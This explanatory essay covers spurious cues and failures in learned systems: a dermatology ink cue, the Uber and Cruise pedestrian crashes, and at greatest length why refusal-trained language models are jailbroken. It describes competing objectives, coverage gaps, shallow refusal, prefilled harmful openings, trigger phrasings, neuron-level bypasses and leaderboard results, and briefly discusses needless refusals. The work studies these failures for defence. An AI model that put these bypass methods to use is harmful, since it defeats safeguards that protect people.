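Ink can also mislead in the clinic, even when the photographs there match the training data. Suppose one lesion in 20 is malignant, which is odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that ink multiplies the odds by 6, and that a particular lesion's appearance independently multiplies them by 3. A network that uses both correctly will put the odds at 18 to 19, or a 49% chance of cancer. But the dermatologist who drew the ink already put the odds at 6 to 19, or 24%, before consulting the network. If she treats its prediction as a second opinion based only on the skin, she will multiply her own odds by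 18 and arrive at 108 to 19, or 85%, because she has counted her own suspicion twice. The network's prediction was accurate, but she combined it with a suspicion that it had already taken into account through the ink. Hiding the ink from the network would prevent this error, but more representative photographs would not.

Bell and Wang's four objections to a correlation, described earlier, may not all apply to ink. Ink is not part of the disease, and a human examining the skin would be right to ignore it, but it may generalise well from one clinic to the next. A developer has to settle what the tool is for before deciding whether to remove the cue.

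### Would the weather fool a newer network?

Overall brightness probably would not mislead a network, for reasons Branwen gave in discussing the networks of 2017. Engineers commonly standardise each image's pixel values, which tends to remove differences in overall brightness. They also train on copies of each picture that have been randomly brightened, darkened, cropped and recoloured. Convolutional networks, the usual image networks of the period, respond more to edges and shapes than to averages. For a small task, engineers typically start with a network already trained on a million or more varied images, so it has useful features before it is trained on tanks. And if a network were detecting brightness, a heat map of its answers would show influence scattered over the whole picture instead of concentrated on a vehicle, which ought to alert anyone who looked at it.

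In a 2017 paper on their visualisation tool Picasso, which quotes the tank story as motivation, Henderson and Rothe covered parts of a tank photograph and gave it to a standard image network. Blocking the tank's treads affected the network's output more than blocking the sky, which made little difference. This single demonstration shows that a network with broad training can ignore the sky. It does not show whether a network trained on a few hundred pictures from two days would do the same.

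Most of these safeguards also address only brightness. Standardising the pixels doesn't remove a metal token, a ruler or the rail of a fishing boat from an image, and a network that favours edges may detect such objects more easily. Cropping might remove some of these cues from some copies, but only by chance. The weather is therefore a poor guide to which cues a careful modern team would miss.

Branwen doubts that biased data often cause serious trouble. If they did, he argues, there would be plenty of real examples of systems that became entirely useless in deployment, and people would not need a fiction from the 1960s. That standard is too strict, because a model can get much worse without becoming useless. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros trained classifiers on one collection of photographs and tested them on another. A car classifier trained on the ImageNet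 collection scored 57% on ImageNet photographs but 36% on those from another collection, PASCAL. It lost more than a third of its score in a test that involved no tricks. As Branwen says, no pairing of collections brought performance down to nearly nothing, so the classifiers had learned something general about cars.

A drop like that shows that a model depended on something about its original source, but doesn't identify what. Winkler and colleagues' method of changing one cue and holding the rest of the picture fixed can identify it, but doesn't measure how often the cue will mislead anyone in practice. A saliency map is quicker than either test and can suggest a possible cue, as it did with the bubbles.

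Better models seem to drop some cues, though they can pick up others. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) compared an older kind of image classifier with a convolutional network on the PASCAL photographs. The older one recognised horses by a copyright watermark. The network used the horse itself, but it may have recognised aeroplanes partly by the sky behind them. Lynch and colleagues (2023) found that the networks they tested on dog breeds still relied heavily on the backgrounds. These results date from 2011 to 2023, and none measures how far the much larger models of 2026 rely on such cues.

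## Why did self-driving cars fail to protect pedestrians in the Uber and Cruise cases?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an experimental self-driving car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had built the driving system and installed it in a Volvo SUV, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. People often retell the crash as a version of the tank story, in which the car had supposedly learned to recognise pedestrians by the crosswalks around them, and Herzberg was not on one. In this account, the crosswalk was a proxy feature for a person, as sunshine was for a tank.

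*Blind Spot*, a news item from November 2019, retells the case this way, describing the crosswalk as a feature that the car's model used to classify pedestrians. But it opens with a different cause, that Uber had programmed the software to ignore jaywalkers. *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018 Wasn't Programmed to Spot Jaywalkers* (Beene and Levin, 2019) also reported a gap in the programming. These faults need different fixes. More training examples of people away from crosswalks might remove a cue that the model learned from data, whereas a programmer would have to rewrite a hand-written rule.

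### What the crosswalk rule did

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published the evidence behind these accounts. Its *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the software, and *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), released two weeks later, gives the agency's conclusions.

The retelling has some basis in these documents. Both say in one sentence that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, or correctly predicted her path, because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk and the design did not account for jaywalkers. On its own, that sentence could mean that her location caused the wrong label. But it combines classification and prediction, which the final report separates elsewhere. There, the NTSB writes that the software could detect and identify pedestrians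 but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking.

In this software, a goal was an assumption about where an object was heading. After radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) detected an object, the software labelled it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and assigned a goal that suited the label. For example, the goal for a vehicle in a traffic lane was normally to continue along that lane. The software then combined the goal with the object's earlier positions, known as its tracking history, to predict possible paths. If one of those paths crossed the car's own, the car changed its speed or course.

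Uber's software assigned no explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. The retelling leaves out an exception to this rule. If the software kept detecting someone and classifying them as a pedestrian, it could still predict a path across the road from their observed speed. Both the rule and the exception would have been useless if the software could recognise pedestrians only at crosswalks. Crosswalks may still have influenced the labels, but the NTSB presents no evidence of that and treats the missing allowance for jaywalkers as a design issue.

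The crosswalk rule also never applied to Herzberg, because it covered only objects labeled "pedestrian" and the software never gave her that label. If Uber had changed only this rule, so that the software could predict pedestrians crossing anywhere, it would still have treated her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. By the repair test, the rule did not cause this crash by itself. The NTSB lists it as one of three reasons why the software predicted the wrong path. The other two, the wrong labels and the loss of tracking history, contributed more.

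### How the software lost her path

Radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. The NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct what happened next.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
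| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The wrong labels were so harmful because the software was also designed to stop using an object's tracking history whenever its label changed. After each change, it treated Herzberg as a new object with no past positions, so it had no speed or direction for her. The predictions therefore alternated between treating her as stationary, just after a label change, and treating her as traffic moving along the lane, once a "vehicle" or "bicycle" label had lasted a little longer. The radar had estimated a speed for her at the start, but the software had no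 velocity for the "new" object that lidar detected 0.4 seconds later.

The pedestrian had just entered the left lane, which is 13.6 feet wide, 3.9 seconds before impact, and she was partly in the car's lane 2.4 seconds later. She was therefore walking briskly, at about 4 mph. Software that kept her past positions and extended the line through them would have predicted that she would be in front of the car, whatever label it gave her. The car was still 243 feet from the point of impact when she entered the left lane. It could have stopped in that distance by braking at about 0.28 times the acceleration due to gravity (g), and Uber allowed the system to brake at up to 0.71 g. Keeping the tracking history would probably have prevented the crash even with the same bad labels, although the NTSB reports no test of that change alone.

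The labels are the part of this sequence most likely to have come from training. The NTSB mentions that developers of such systems rely on machine learning, but it gives no training cause for the switching labels. It says only that identifying objects is challenging for any automated driving system. The same log could have resulted from too few training examples of people pushing bicycles (distribution shift), a misleading cue in the training data (spurious correlation) or too little detail from the sensors (capability failure), so the published evidence isn't enough to classify this part of the crash. Some of the switching may have come from the priority scheme in Uber's software, which favoured certain sensors and more recent observations, rather than from training.

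Unfamiliar conditions explain only part of the crash, though. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course. The company knew about the hazard and relied on its operators to deal with it.

### One second without braking

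By 1.5 seconds before impact, Herzberg was partly in the car's lane. The software had labelled her as an unknown, stationary object, so it planned to steer around her to the right. At 1.2 seconds it relabelled her as a bicycle and predicted that her path would put her fully in the car's way. The steering plan no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency for the first time.

Uber defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or changing the deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held back its planned braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this action suppression, and the software didn't warn the operator when it began. Uber told investigators it was worried about false alarms,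 which could make the car brake or swerve violently when there was no need.

After that second, the car braked up to Uber's limits if doing so could still prevent a collision. If it could not, the software sounded an alert and started to slow the car gradually. It would not brake hard merely to soften an impact. In Tempe, the alert and gradual slowing began 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. The car had already slowed slightly, but only because its route included a right turn ahead.

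The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of how much these choices mattered. When the emergency began, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 73 feet from the point of impact. Tempe police determined that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop it in about 68 feet. Full braking at that moment might just have stopped the car before it hit Herzberg. Even with a 0.2-second delay in the brakes, the car would have hit her at about 14 mph instead of 39.

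Uber's limits ruled out braking like that. They capped how quickly deceleration could change, so the car needed more than a second to reach even its maximum permitted deceleration. Removing only the limits or only the one-second wait would have achieved little. If the software had started braking at once but kept to the limits, the car would still have hit her at 30 mph or more. With the wait but no limits, it would have had 0.2 seconds to brake and would have slowed by only a few mph.

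Uber's system reported no sensor or software failures during the trip, and its braking worked as designed. This still counts as an engineering error in the broad sense that includes faulty system design. Suppressing the manoeuvre had a defensible purpose, and the NTSB accepts that doing so briefly may be reasonable in a system that produces false alarms. It objects to combining the pause with a design that ruled out braking to lessen a crash, because that left almost everything to the operator.

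### The protection that was switched off or missing

The Volvo came with its own factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no way to choose between competing commands.

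Volvo later simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes engaged 1.4 seconds before it. In 17 of the variations, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

Volvo assumed in its simulation that the sensors worked perfectly, and it had an interest in the result. It had also designed the pedestrian function for speeds up to 43 mph, almost exactly the car's speed at the time. But a test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, provides some independent support. Thatcham sent a standard car of the same model towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially. In Volvo's simulation, braking began only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software registered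 its emergency, so the two systems differed mostly in how they responded once they had detected the danger. Leaving the factory system on would probably have prevented Herzberg's death without any change to Uber's classifier.

The operator, who was the last safeguard, was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the centre console. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up again about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the collision and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

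So an attentive operator also passes the repair test, but a company can't get one just by telling its staff to watch the road. The NTSB cites consistent research findings that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. People also miss more failures when they are rare, an effect known as automation complacency. The operator had completed this route in autonomous mode 73 times. On her previous loop that evening, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road, and nothing had happened.

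Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other used a laptop to follow the car's path and record unusual events. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and merged the two jobs, which let it run more cars. A second person might have noticed Herzberg or objected to the television show. But keeping a second operator is less certain to have helped than the other fixes, because that operator's main job involved a screen.

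Supervisors could have discovered the operator's phone use from the camera that filmed the driver's seat. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found 18 operators breaking its phone policy, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. But it usually checked the video only after somebody reported a problem, and investigators found no sign that it had ever reviewed this operator's video. Uber's self-driving group had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The NTSB listed poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and blamed all three on this inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

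Changing the culture would have saved Herzberg only by changing something more specific, such as the braking rules or the checks on operators. But the culture helps explain why so many protections were missing at once. The crash fits the definition of a system failure well, since Herzberg could have survived the bad labels if the software had kept its tracking history, the factory braking system had been working, or somebody had been watching the road.

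### What the revised software shows

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with many changes. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to make a collision less severe, and let deceleration increase four times as fast. It moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on, and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking commands would take priority. It put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds.

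Uber then ran the recorded sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. Uber told the NTSB that this version correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian about 290 feet away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. Uber also said that the software predicted she would cross the car's path, and that it would have started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact.

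This is decent evidence that software could have prevented the crash with the same sensors, but it doesn't show which change was responsible. The tested version included changes besides those the NTSB describes. A new crossing goal or a longer memory for positions wouldn't explain why the label became correct, so something in perception had presumably improved too. Uber also ran the test itself, on a case its engineers had been studying for months. And the company resumed testing at no more than 25 mph, so its report that the changes had not caused extra false alarms is weak evidence about driving at 45 mph.

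### San Francisco and the second movement

The other case involved Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, and then a Cruise car hit her and dragged her along the road. The fire department's statement mentioned only the driverless car. Cruise showed journalists a video of the first collision that stopped before its own car reached her. That night, its communications staff drafted a line for reporters claiming that the car had stopped immediately after the impact. Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company kept giving the media an incomplete account.

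In January 2024, Cruise filed a fuller investigation report with the California Public Utilities Commission, including a redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines in the filing and draws harsher conclusions about the car's design.

The woman had entered the crosswalk against the signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and then stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan in that lane hit her at about 22 mph. The impact threw her in front of the Cruise car, which hit her 2.9 seconds later at 18.6 mph.

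The Cruise car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was still crossing its lane, because a machine-learning model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman argues that this was inconsistent with a California rule on taking care near pedestrians in crosswalks. The prediction was correct, though, and she left the lane. The failure came afterwards. The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, but the software checked only whether either path would conflict with the Cruise car's own. After the Nissan struck her, the software tracked her only intermittently. The car finally braked because something was occupying the road ahead, not because it was still tracking a person there.

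It is disputed whether the car could have avoided the pedestrian. Exponent calculated that the car had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact to miss her completely. She landed in its lane at that same moment, so a car that waited for her to land would have needed to react instantly. Exponent concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It assumes that a person needs 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, plus more than a second to brake.

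Koopman replies that the car had information about the danger much earlier, and that the industry advertises reactions faster than a human's. He has the better argument on this point, because the Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before the last moment at which braking would have worked. If the computer had responded to that collision by braking within two seconds, the car would have missed her. Exponent's statement that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the system had reacted to the Nissan is hard to reconcile with its own stopping calculation. Exponent does accept that the failure to anticipate her entering the lane contributed to the crash.

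The dragging has a clearer explanation. The car's front wheel ran over the woman, and the car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later it began to move again, because its collision-detection software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed the car to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact, but the right response here was an emergency stop. The pull-over was meant to bring the car to what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the danger of another crash. Instead the car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph.

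Exponent attributes the wrong inference to an inaccurate track, meaning the software's estimate of the woman's position differed from her actual position. She was low and close to the car, and Koopman explains that the car's body blocked much of the lidar's view of that area. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them. The software eventually stopped the car because a wheel was slipping against her body. Without the wheel slip, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

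A mistake in the map also contributed, according to Exponent. The car was already in the outermost lane when it first stopped, so it did not need to move. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software did not classify the position as a valid place to stop.

According to Exponent, the car's unsteady classification of the pedestrian did not affect its response, because after a collision Cruise's software treated every object other than a vehicle as it would treat a pedestrian. The car drove on because of an error about where she was, which a correct label would not have fixed. Exponent's conclusions don't state whether Cruise trained the collision detector or wrote it by hand, so they don't show that the wrong inference came from learning.

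Any of three repairs would probably have prevented the dragging, but not the first impact. An accurate reading of the collision would have triggered the emergency stop, and a correct map would have let the car treat its first stop as final. Koopman suggests requiring approval from Cruise's remote staff before a car moves again when it may have hit a pedestrian. This is the most robust of the three repairs, because maps and sensors will sometimes be wrong. The remote staff connected within five seconds, when the car was already pulling over, and one later recalled seeing the woman flung onto the hood and hearing the bumps. Exponent found no hardware or software fault, which Koopman takes to show the importance of functional insufficiencies, cases in which everything works as built but the design cannot handle the situation.

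Cruise chose to repair the software, and in November 2023 it recalled the versions running on 950 driverless cars. It described the defect as a collision detector that could make a car pull over when it should stay still, for instance after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground. According to NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, Cruise said that an updated car would have remained stationary on 2 October. This claim covers only the car's second movement.

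## Why do language models trained to refuse still comply with some requests?

Some users deliberately try to make language models fail, which nobody did with the Uber or Cruise software. A *jailbreak* is an input that leads a model to comply with a request its makers trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks have several possible causes, and each needs a different repair. The model may have learned a surface sign of harmful requests (a proxy feature) instead of harmfulness itself, its training objectives may conflict, or its training examples may have gaps. People who cite jailbreaks alongside the tank story imply the first cause.

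### How developers train a model to refuse

Training begins with pretraining, in which a program adjusts the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. The resulting base model will continue harmful text as well as harmless text. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues gave 330 harmful requests to the base version of Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta. The base model gave harmful answers to 69% of them, while the version that Meta had trained to refuse gave none.

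Developers then fine-tune the base model on example requests paired with good answers. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses refusals for harmful requests and helpful answers for both everyday requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous. The helpful answers are necessary because a model trained only on refusals could lower its loss by refusing everything.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from a reward model trained on people's ratings. In a variant called Constitutional AI, a model rates the answers using written principles. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) credits both methods with making models much more robust to harmful requests, but notes that stronger safety training can also make them refuse harmless ones. Developers no longer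 always aim for a flat refusal. The tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the company's current flagship model, mainly score whether an answer stays within OpenAI's safety policies, so a model can pass without refusing.

### Training aims that compete

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations for why refusal training fails. One is that developers train the same model to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and an attacker can write a request that makes these aims conflict.

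Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the objective used in reinforcement learning. The version that GPT-4 built on includes a penalty for moving too far from the base model. Leaving out a further term for pretraining, the objective is to maximise:

average of r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to request x. KL measures how far the trained model's answer probabilities, π, have moved from the base model's, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible solution has a known form. If we treat "refuse" and "comply" as two single answers, it is:

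odds of refusing = base model's odds of refusing × exp[(r_refuse − r_comply) / β]

Suppose the base model is 9 times as likely to comply with a plainly worded harmful request as to refuse it, and the reward gap is 6β. Training then multiplies the odds of refusing by e^6, or about 403, so the odds become 403 to 9 and the trained model refuses 98% of the time. If an attacker rewords the request so that the base model is 10,000 times as likely to comply as to refuse, and the reward gap stays the same, the odds become 403 to 10,000 and the trained model refuses only 4% of the time.

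This failure comes from a wrong objective. The makers wanted a refusal however the attacker worded the request, but they trained the model to trade refusal off against staying close to the base model. Raising the reward gap to 12β would make the model refuse the reworded request 94% of the time. But it would also amplify any mistake in the reward for harmless requests, which is one way stronger safety training can produce needless refusals.

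Wei and colleagues tested about 30 attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models of spring 2023, using 32 harmful requests drawn from the developers' safety testing. With no attack, GPT-4 complied with 3% of the requests and Claude with none. Under one attack that exploited its training to follow instructions, GPT-4 complied with 25%. When Wei and colleagues reversed the content of the attack's instructions but kept the layout, GPT-4 complied with none of the requests. The failure therefore depended on what the instructions asked for, since the unusual layout alone did not cause it.

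### Abilities that refusal training does not cover

The other explanation is a gap in coverage, which Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more languages, formats and styles than refusal training does, so a model may understand a kind of request that it was never trained to refuse. This is a covariate shift, a type of distribution shift, because the input looks unlike the examples in refusal training but the right response is still to refuse.

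Wei and colleagues put harmful requests into an unusual format. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't understand them, and 91% of the outcomes were unclear. GPT-4 understood them and complied with 34%. The failure appeared because the model became more capable, so it wasn't a capability failure. Wei and colleagues conclude that scaling up alone won't fix either problem, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

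Adding training examples should help to separate the two explanations. Under the formula above, more examples don't change the best solution, so a failure caused purely by competing aims would persist, while one caused by a gap in coverage should disappear. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. All the role-play attacks failed on that model, including one that worked on 75% of the requests to GPT-4. Wei and colleagues attributed such attacks largely to competing aims, but targeted training seems to have stopped them. Gaps in coverage therefore look like at least part of the cause, although the two models differed in many other ways and Anthropic may also have changed the objective.

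Claude's other gaps stayed open. For every one of the 32 requests, at least one of the attacks got Claude to comply.

Later work has mostly refined these explanations without deciding between them. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent hypothesis and says the specific reasons for failure are still not understood well enough. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) claims to validate the coverage explanation by combining attacks that a model can resist one at a time. But competing aims would produce the same result. In the worked example, which has no gap in coverage, an attack that makes the base model 10 times as likely to comply lowers the refusal rate from 98% to 82%, and two such attacks together lower it to 31%.

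### Does refusal depend on the first few words?

Qi and colleagues found that the Llama model trained to refuse opened its answers to their 330 harmful requests with one of two stock phrases 96% of the time. They then started the base model's answers with a refusing phrase. The base model had not been trained to refuse, but its rate of harmful answers fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. A model that has begun to refuse will usually carry on refusing, because text that opens with a refusal normally continues that way.

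Safety training can therefore take a shortcut. Let h be a harmful answer to request x, and h₁ its first token. The probability of the whole answer is:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁)

Training can reduce the probability of a harmful answer to zero just by making its first token impossible, even if the rest of the answer would still follow with certainty. To test whether this happens in real models, Qi and colleagues compared versions of Llama and Google's Gemma trained to refuse with their base versions, token by token, on harmful answers. The two versions differed much more over the first few tokens than later. When an answer already had a harmful opening, the rate of harmful answers from the models trained to refuse rose from near zero to over 50%.

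Language models trained to refuse can still comply with some requests because they get little practice at stopping once they have begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers for training don't start to help with something harmful and then refuse halfway. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on answers it generates itself, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful openings that would be penalized.

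Qi and colleagues tried a repair that changed only the training data. They wrote 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, and trained the Llama model further on these and on ordinary requests. The success rate of an attack on the opening of the answer fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. The repair also weakened other kinds of attack, but less evenly. For inputs found by automated search, the success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on one test set and from 65.6% to 19.0% on another. The model remained almost as useful on ordinary requests.

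By the repair test, shallow refusal is mostly a gap in the training data's coverage of answers. The data included refusals after harmful requests but not after half-finished harmful answers. Some attacks by search still succeed after the repair, so shallow refusal can't be the whole explanation for them.

By October 2026, researchers treated the finding as established for ordinary safety training. *ShallowDefend* (2026) starts from it and trains a model to assess the request before deciding how to answer, which spreads the effect of training over the whole assessment. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reviews studies that found a similar concentration inside the models, with 5% of a model's neurons accounting for over 90% of the causal effect on safety behaviour, and studies in which changing a single neuron was enough to get past the safeguards.

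*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal state, read at the special tokens that mark the start of the model's turn, distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answer goes on. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* cites evidence that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. A model can apparently represent that an answer is harmful and still produce it, so its refusal may be shallow even when its recognition of harm is not.

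### A misleading cue, a gap or an attacker?

That separation matters for the comparison with the tank detector, whose only useful information about tanks was a weak influence from their shape. If a language model represents the harm in a request and complies anyway, it hasn't simply mistaken the request for a harmless one.

Still, models rely on surface cues to some extent, and the clearest evidence is needless refusals. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), training a model on harmful prompts also makes it refuse more prompts that only look harmful, because the model treats the two as similar. In the early and middle phases of training, the probability of refusing even normal prompts reached about 10%. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates each training refusal into a stock statement of refusal and the reasons for it, and finds that the stock statement contributes significantly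 to false refusals. The stock openings that make refusal shallow may therefore also make models more sensitive to surface cues.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that models were more likely to refuse harmless requests that were close in meaning to learned refusal triggers. Adding harmless training examples that matched those triggers substantially reduced the needless refusals, as one would expect if the triggers were proxy features. But the models still resisted jailbreaks, so they can't have depended on those triggers alone to recognise harmful requests. The tests used automatic detectors, including one that looks for refusal keywords, which may miss subtler changes.

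A cue can explain a jailbreak only if it makes the model comply with a request it should refuse. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) looked for such a cue in OLMo-2-7B, whose fine-tuning data they could examine. Some sentence patterns were common in a part of that data that contained no refusals. When they added text with one of these patterns to 1,000 harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from 40% to 2.5%, the largest drop they measured.

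Of the jailbreak results, this one most resembles the tank story, because the text appeared alongside compliance in training but had nothing to do with whether a request was harmful. It is less clear that the sentence pattern was the cue. When Shaib and colleagues kept the pattern but substituted synonyms, the refusal rate was 35.7%, only slightly below the starting rate of 40%. The model seems to have relied more on the exact wording from training than on grammar. Patterns from mathematics problems often raised the refusal rate, in one case to 78.5%. The starting rate was also poor, so the size of the effect may not carry over to models with better safety training.

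Jailbreaks can also be seen as a security problem, in which the model competently follows instructions from a skilled adversary. Wei and colleagues note that a jailbreak draws out an ability the model has, whereas the classic attacks on image classifiers cause errors. Xander Davies argues in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that safeguards improve mainly because developers put effort and money into them, not because models become more capable. The industry has begun to treat jailbreaks as security flaws. Business Standard's *Explained* reports that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, has published a framework for grading how severely a jailbreak compromises a model's cybersecurity safeguards.

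These readings predict different things when developers add refusals for one kind of attack.

| Reading | Effect of the added examples | A further test |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses a proxy feature | It may start to refuse harmless requests that share the attack's style | Change the cue and keep the meaning |
| Training left a gap | That attack stops working and unrelated ones continue | Try kinds of attack that were absent from training |
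| The failure is one of security | Attackers look for another weakness | Let them adapt, and measure the cost of success |

Claude v1.3 fits all three rows. Its training against role-play attacks closed only that gap, and an attacker who could switch methods still succeeded. Claude also refused a harmless request when it was written as a role-play attack, which suggests that the extra training had taught it to treat role play itself as a sign of harm. Closing a gap with one-sided examples can create a new spurious correlation, as photographing tanks only in sunshine did.

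The readings are compatible. The security reading identifies where the input came from, while a misleading cue or a gap in coverage explains why the input worked. Removing every attacker would prevent jailbreaks and so pass the repair test, but developers don't control attackers. For most of the attacks described here, the evidence supports gaps in coverage better than a misleading cue. None of this evidence shows a model pursuing a proxy goal.

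### How searching for a failure differs from ordinary shift

An attacker chooses inputs because they make a particular model fail, and chooses different ones after engineers repair it. Fog can also reduce a tank detector's accuracy, but it is no thicker where the detector is weak and doesn't change after the model is retrained, so engineers can estimate how common fog is and collect photographs to match. Importance reweighting, the general remedy for ordinary shift described earlier, needs a stable distribution of inputs in use, and an attacker doesn't provide one.

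The measure of success changes too. For ordinary use, what matters is the average failure rate:

average failure = Σ P_use(x) × fail(x)

Here fail(x) is 1 if the model fails on input x and 0 if it doesn't. An attacker who can search all the inputs will succeed if fail(x) equals 1 for at least one of them.

Suppose a model fails to refuse one in 10,000 wordings of a harmful request. A held-out test of 1,000 random wordings would find no failures about 90% of the time. An attacker who tried 50,000 random wordings would find at least one more than 99% of the time, and one who learned from each attempt would need fewer. The attacker can then reuse the successful wording, so a failure that is rare in the test becomes routine for that user. A universal jailbreak is even worse because it works across many harmful requests.

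OpenAI tested Astra partly against attackers it had not been trained with. One test uses a fixed set of adversarial prompts, half of them written by an automated attacker that played no part in producing Astra's training data. In another, attackers adapt over several turns of conversation, and the model passes at *n* attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models on this test as well, against held-out attackers quite different from those used in training. If so, Astra's adversarial training generalized beyond its examples, which Claude's role-play training in 2023 did not. But these were still OpenAI's own attackers, and people outside the company may look for weaknesses differently.

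### How well do current models resist?

Models now refuse nearly all harmful requests made without an attack. Anthropic reported that its 2025 model Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76% of them. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, also gave harmless responses at a high rate while refusing few harmless requests.

Results under attack are lower and vary more. OpenAI says Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison may overstate Astra's improvement. In the fixed tests described in the system card, the attackers had instructions to break earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says it expected those models to score lower as a result. If it built the cybersecurity set the same way, part of the difference comes from how it chose the prompts.

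For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the security research nonprofit FAR.AI compared four leading models under identical conditions. It combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each model. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biological or cyber threats. The results are in the press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

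| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
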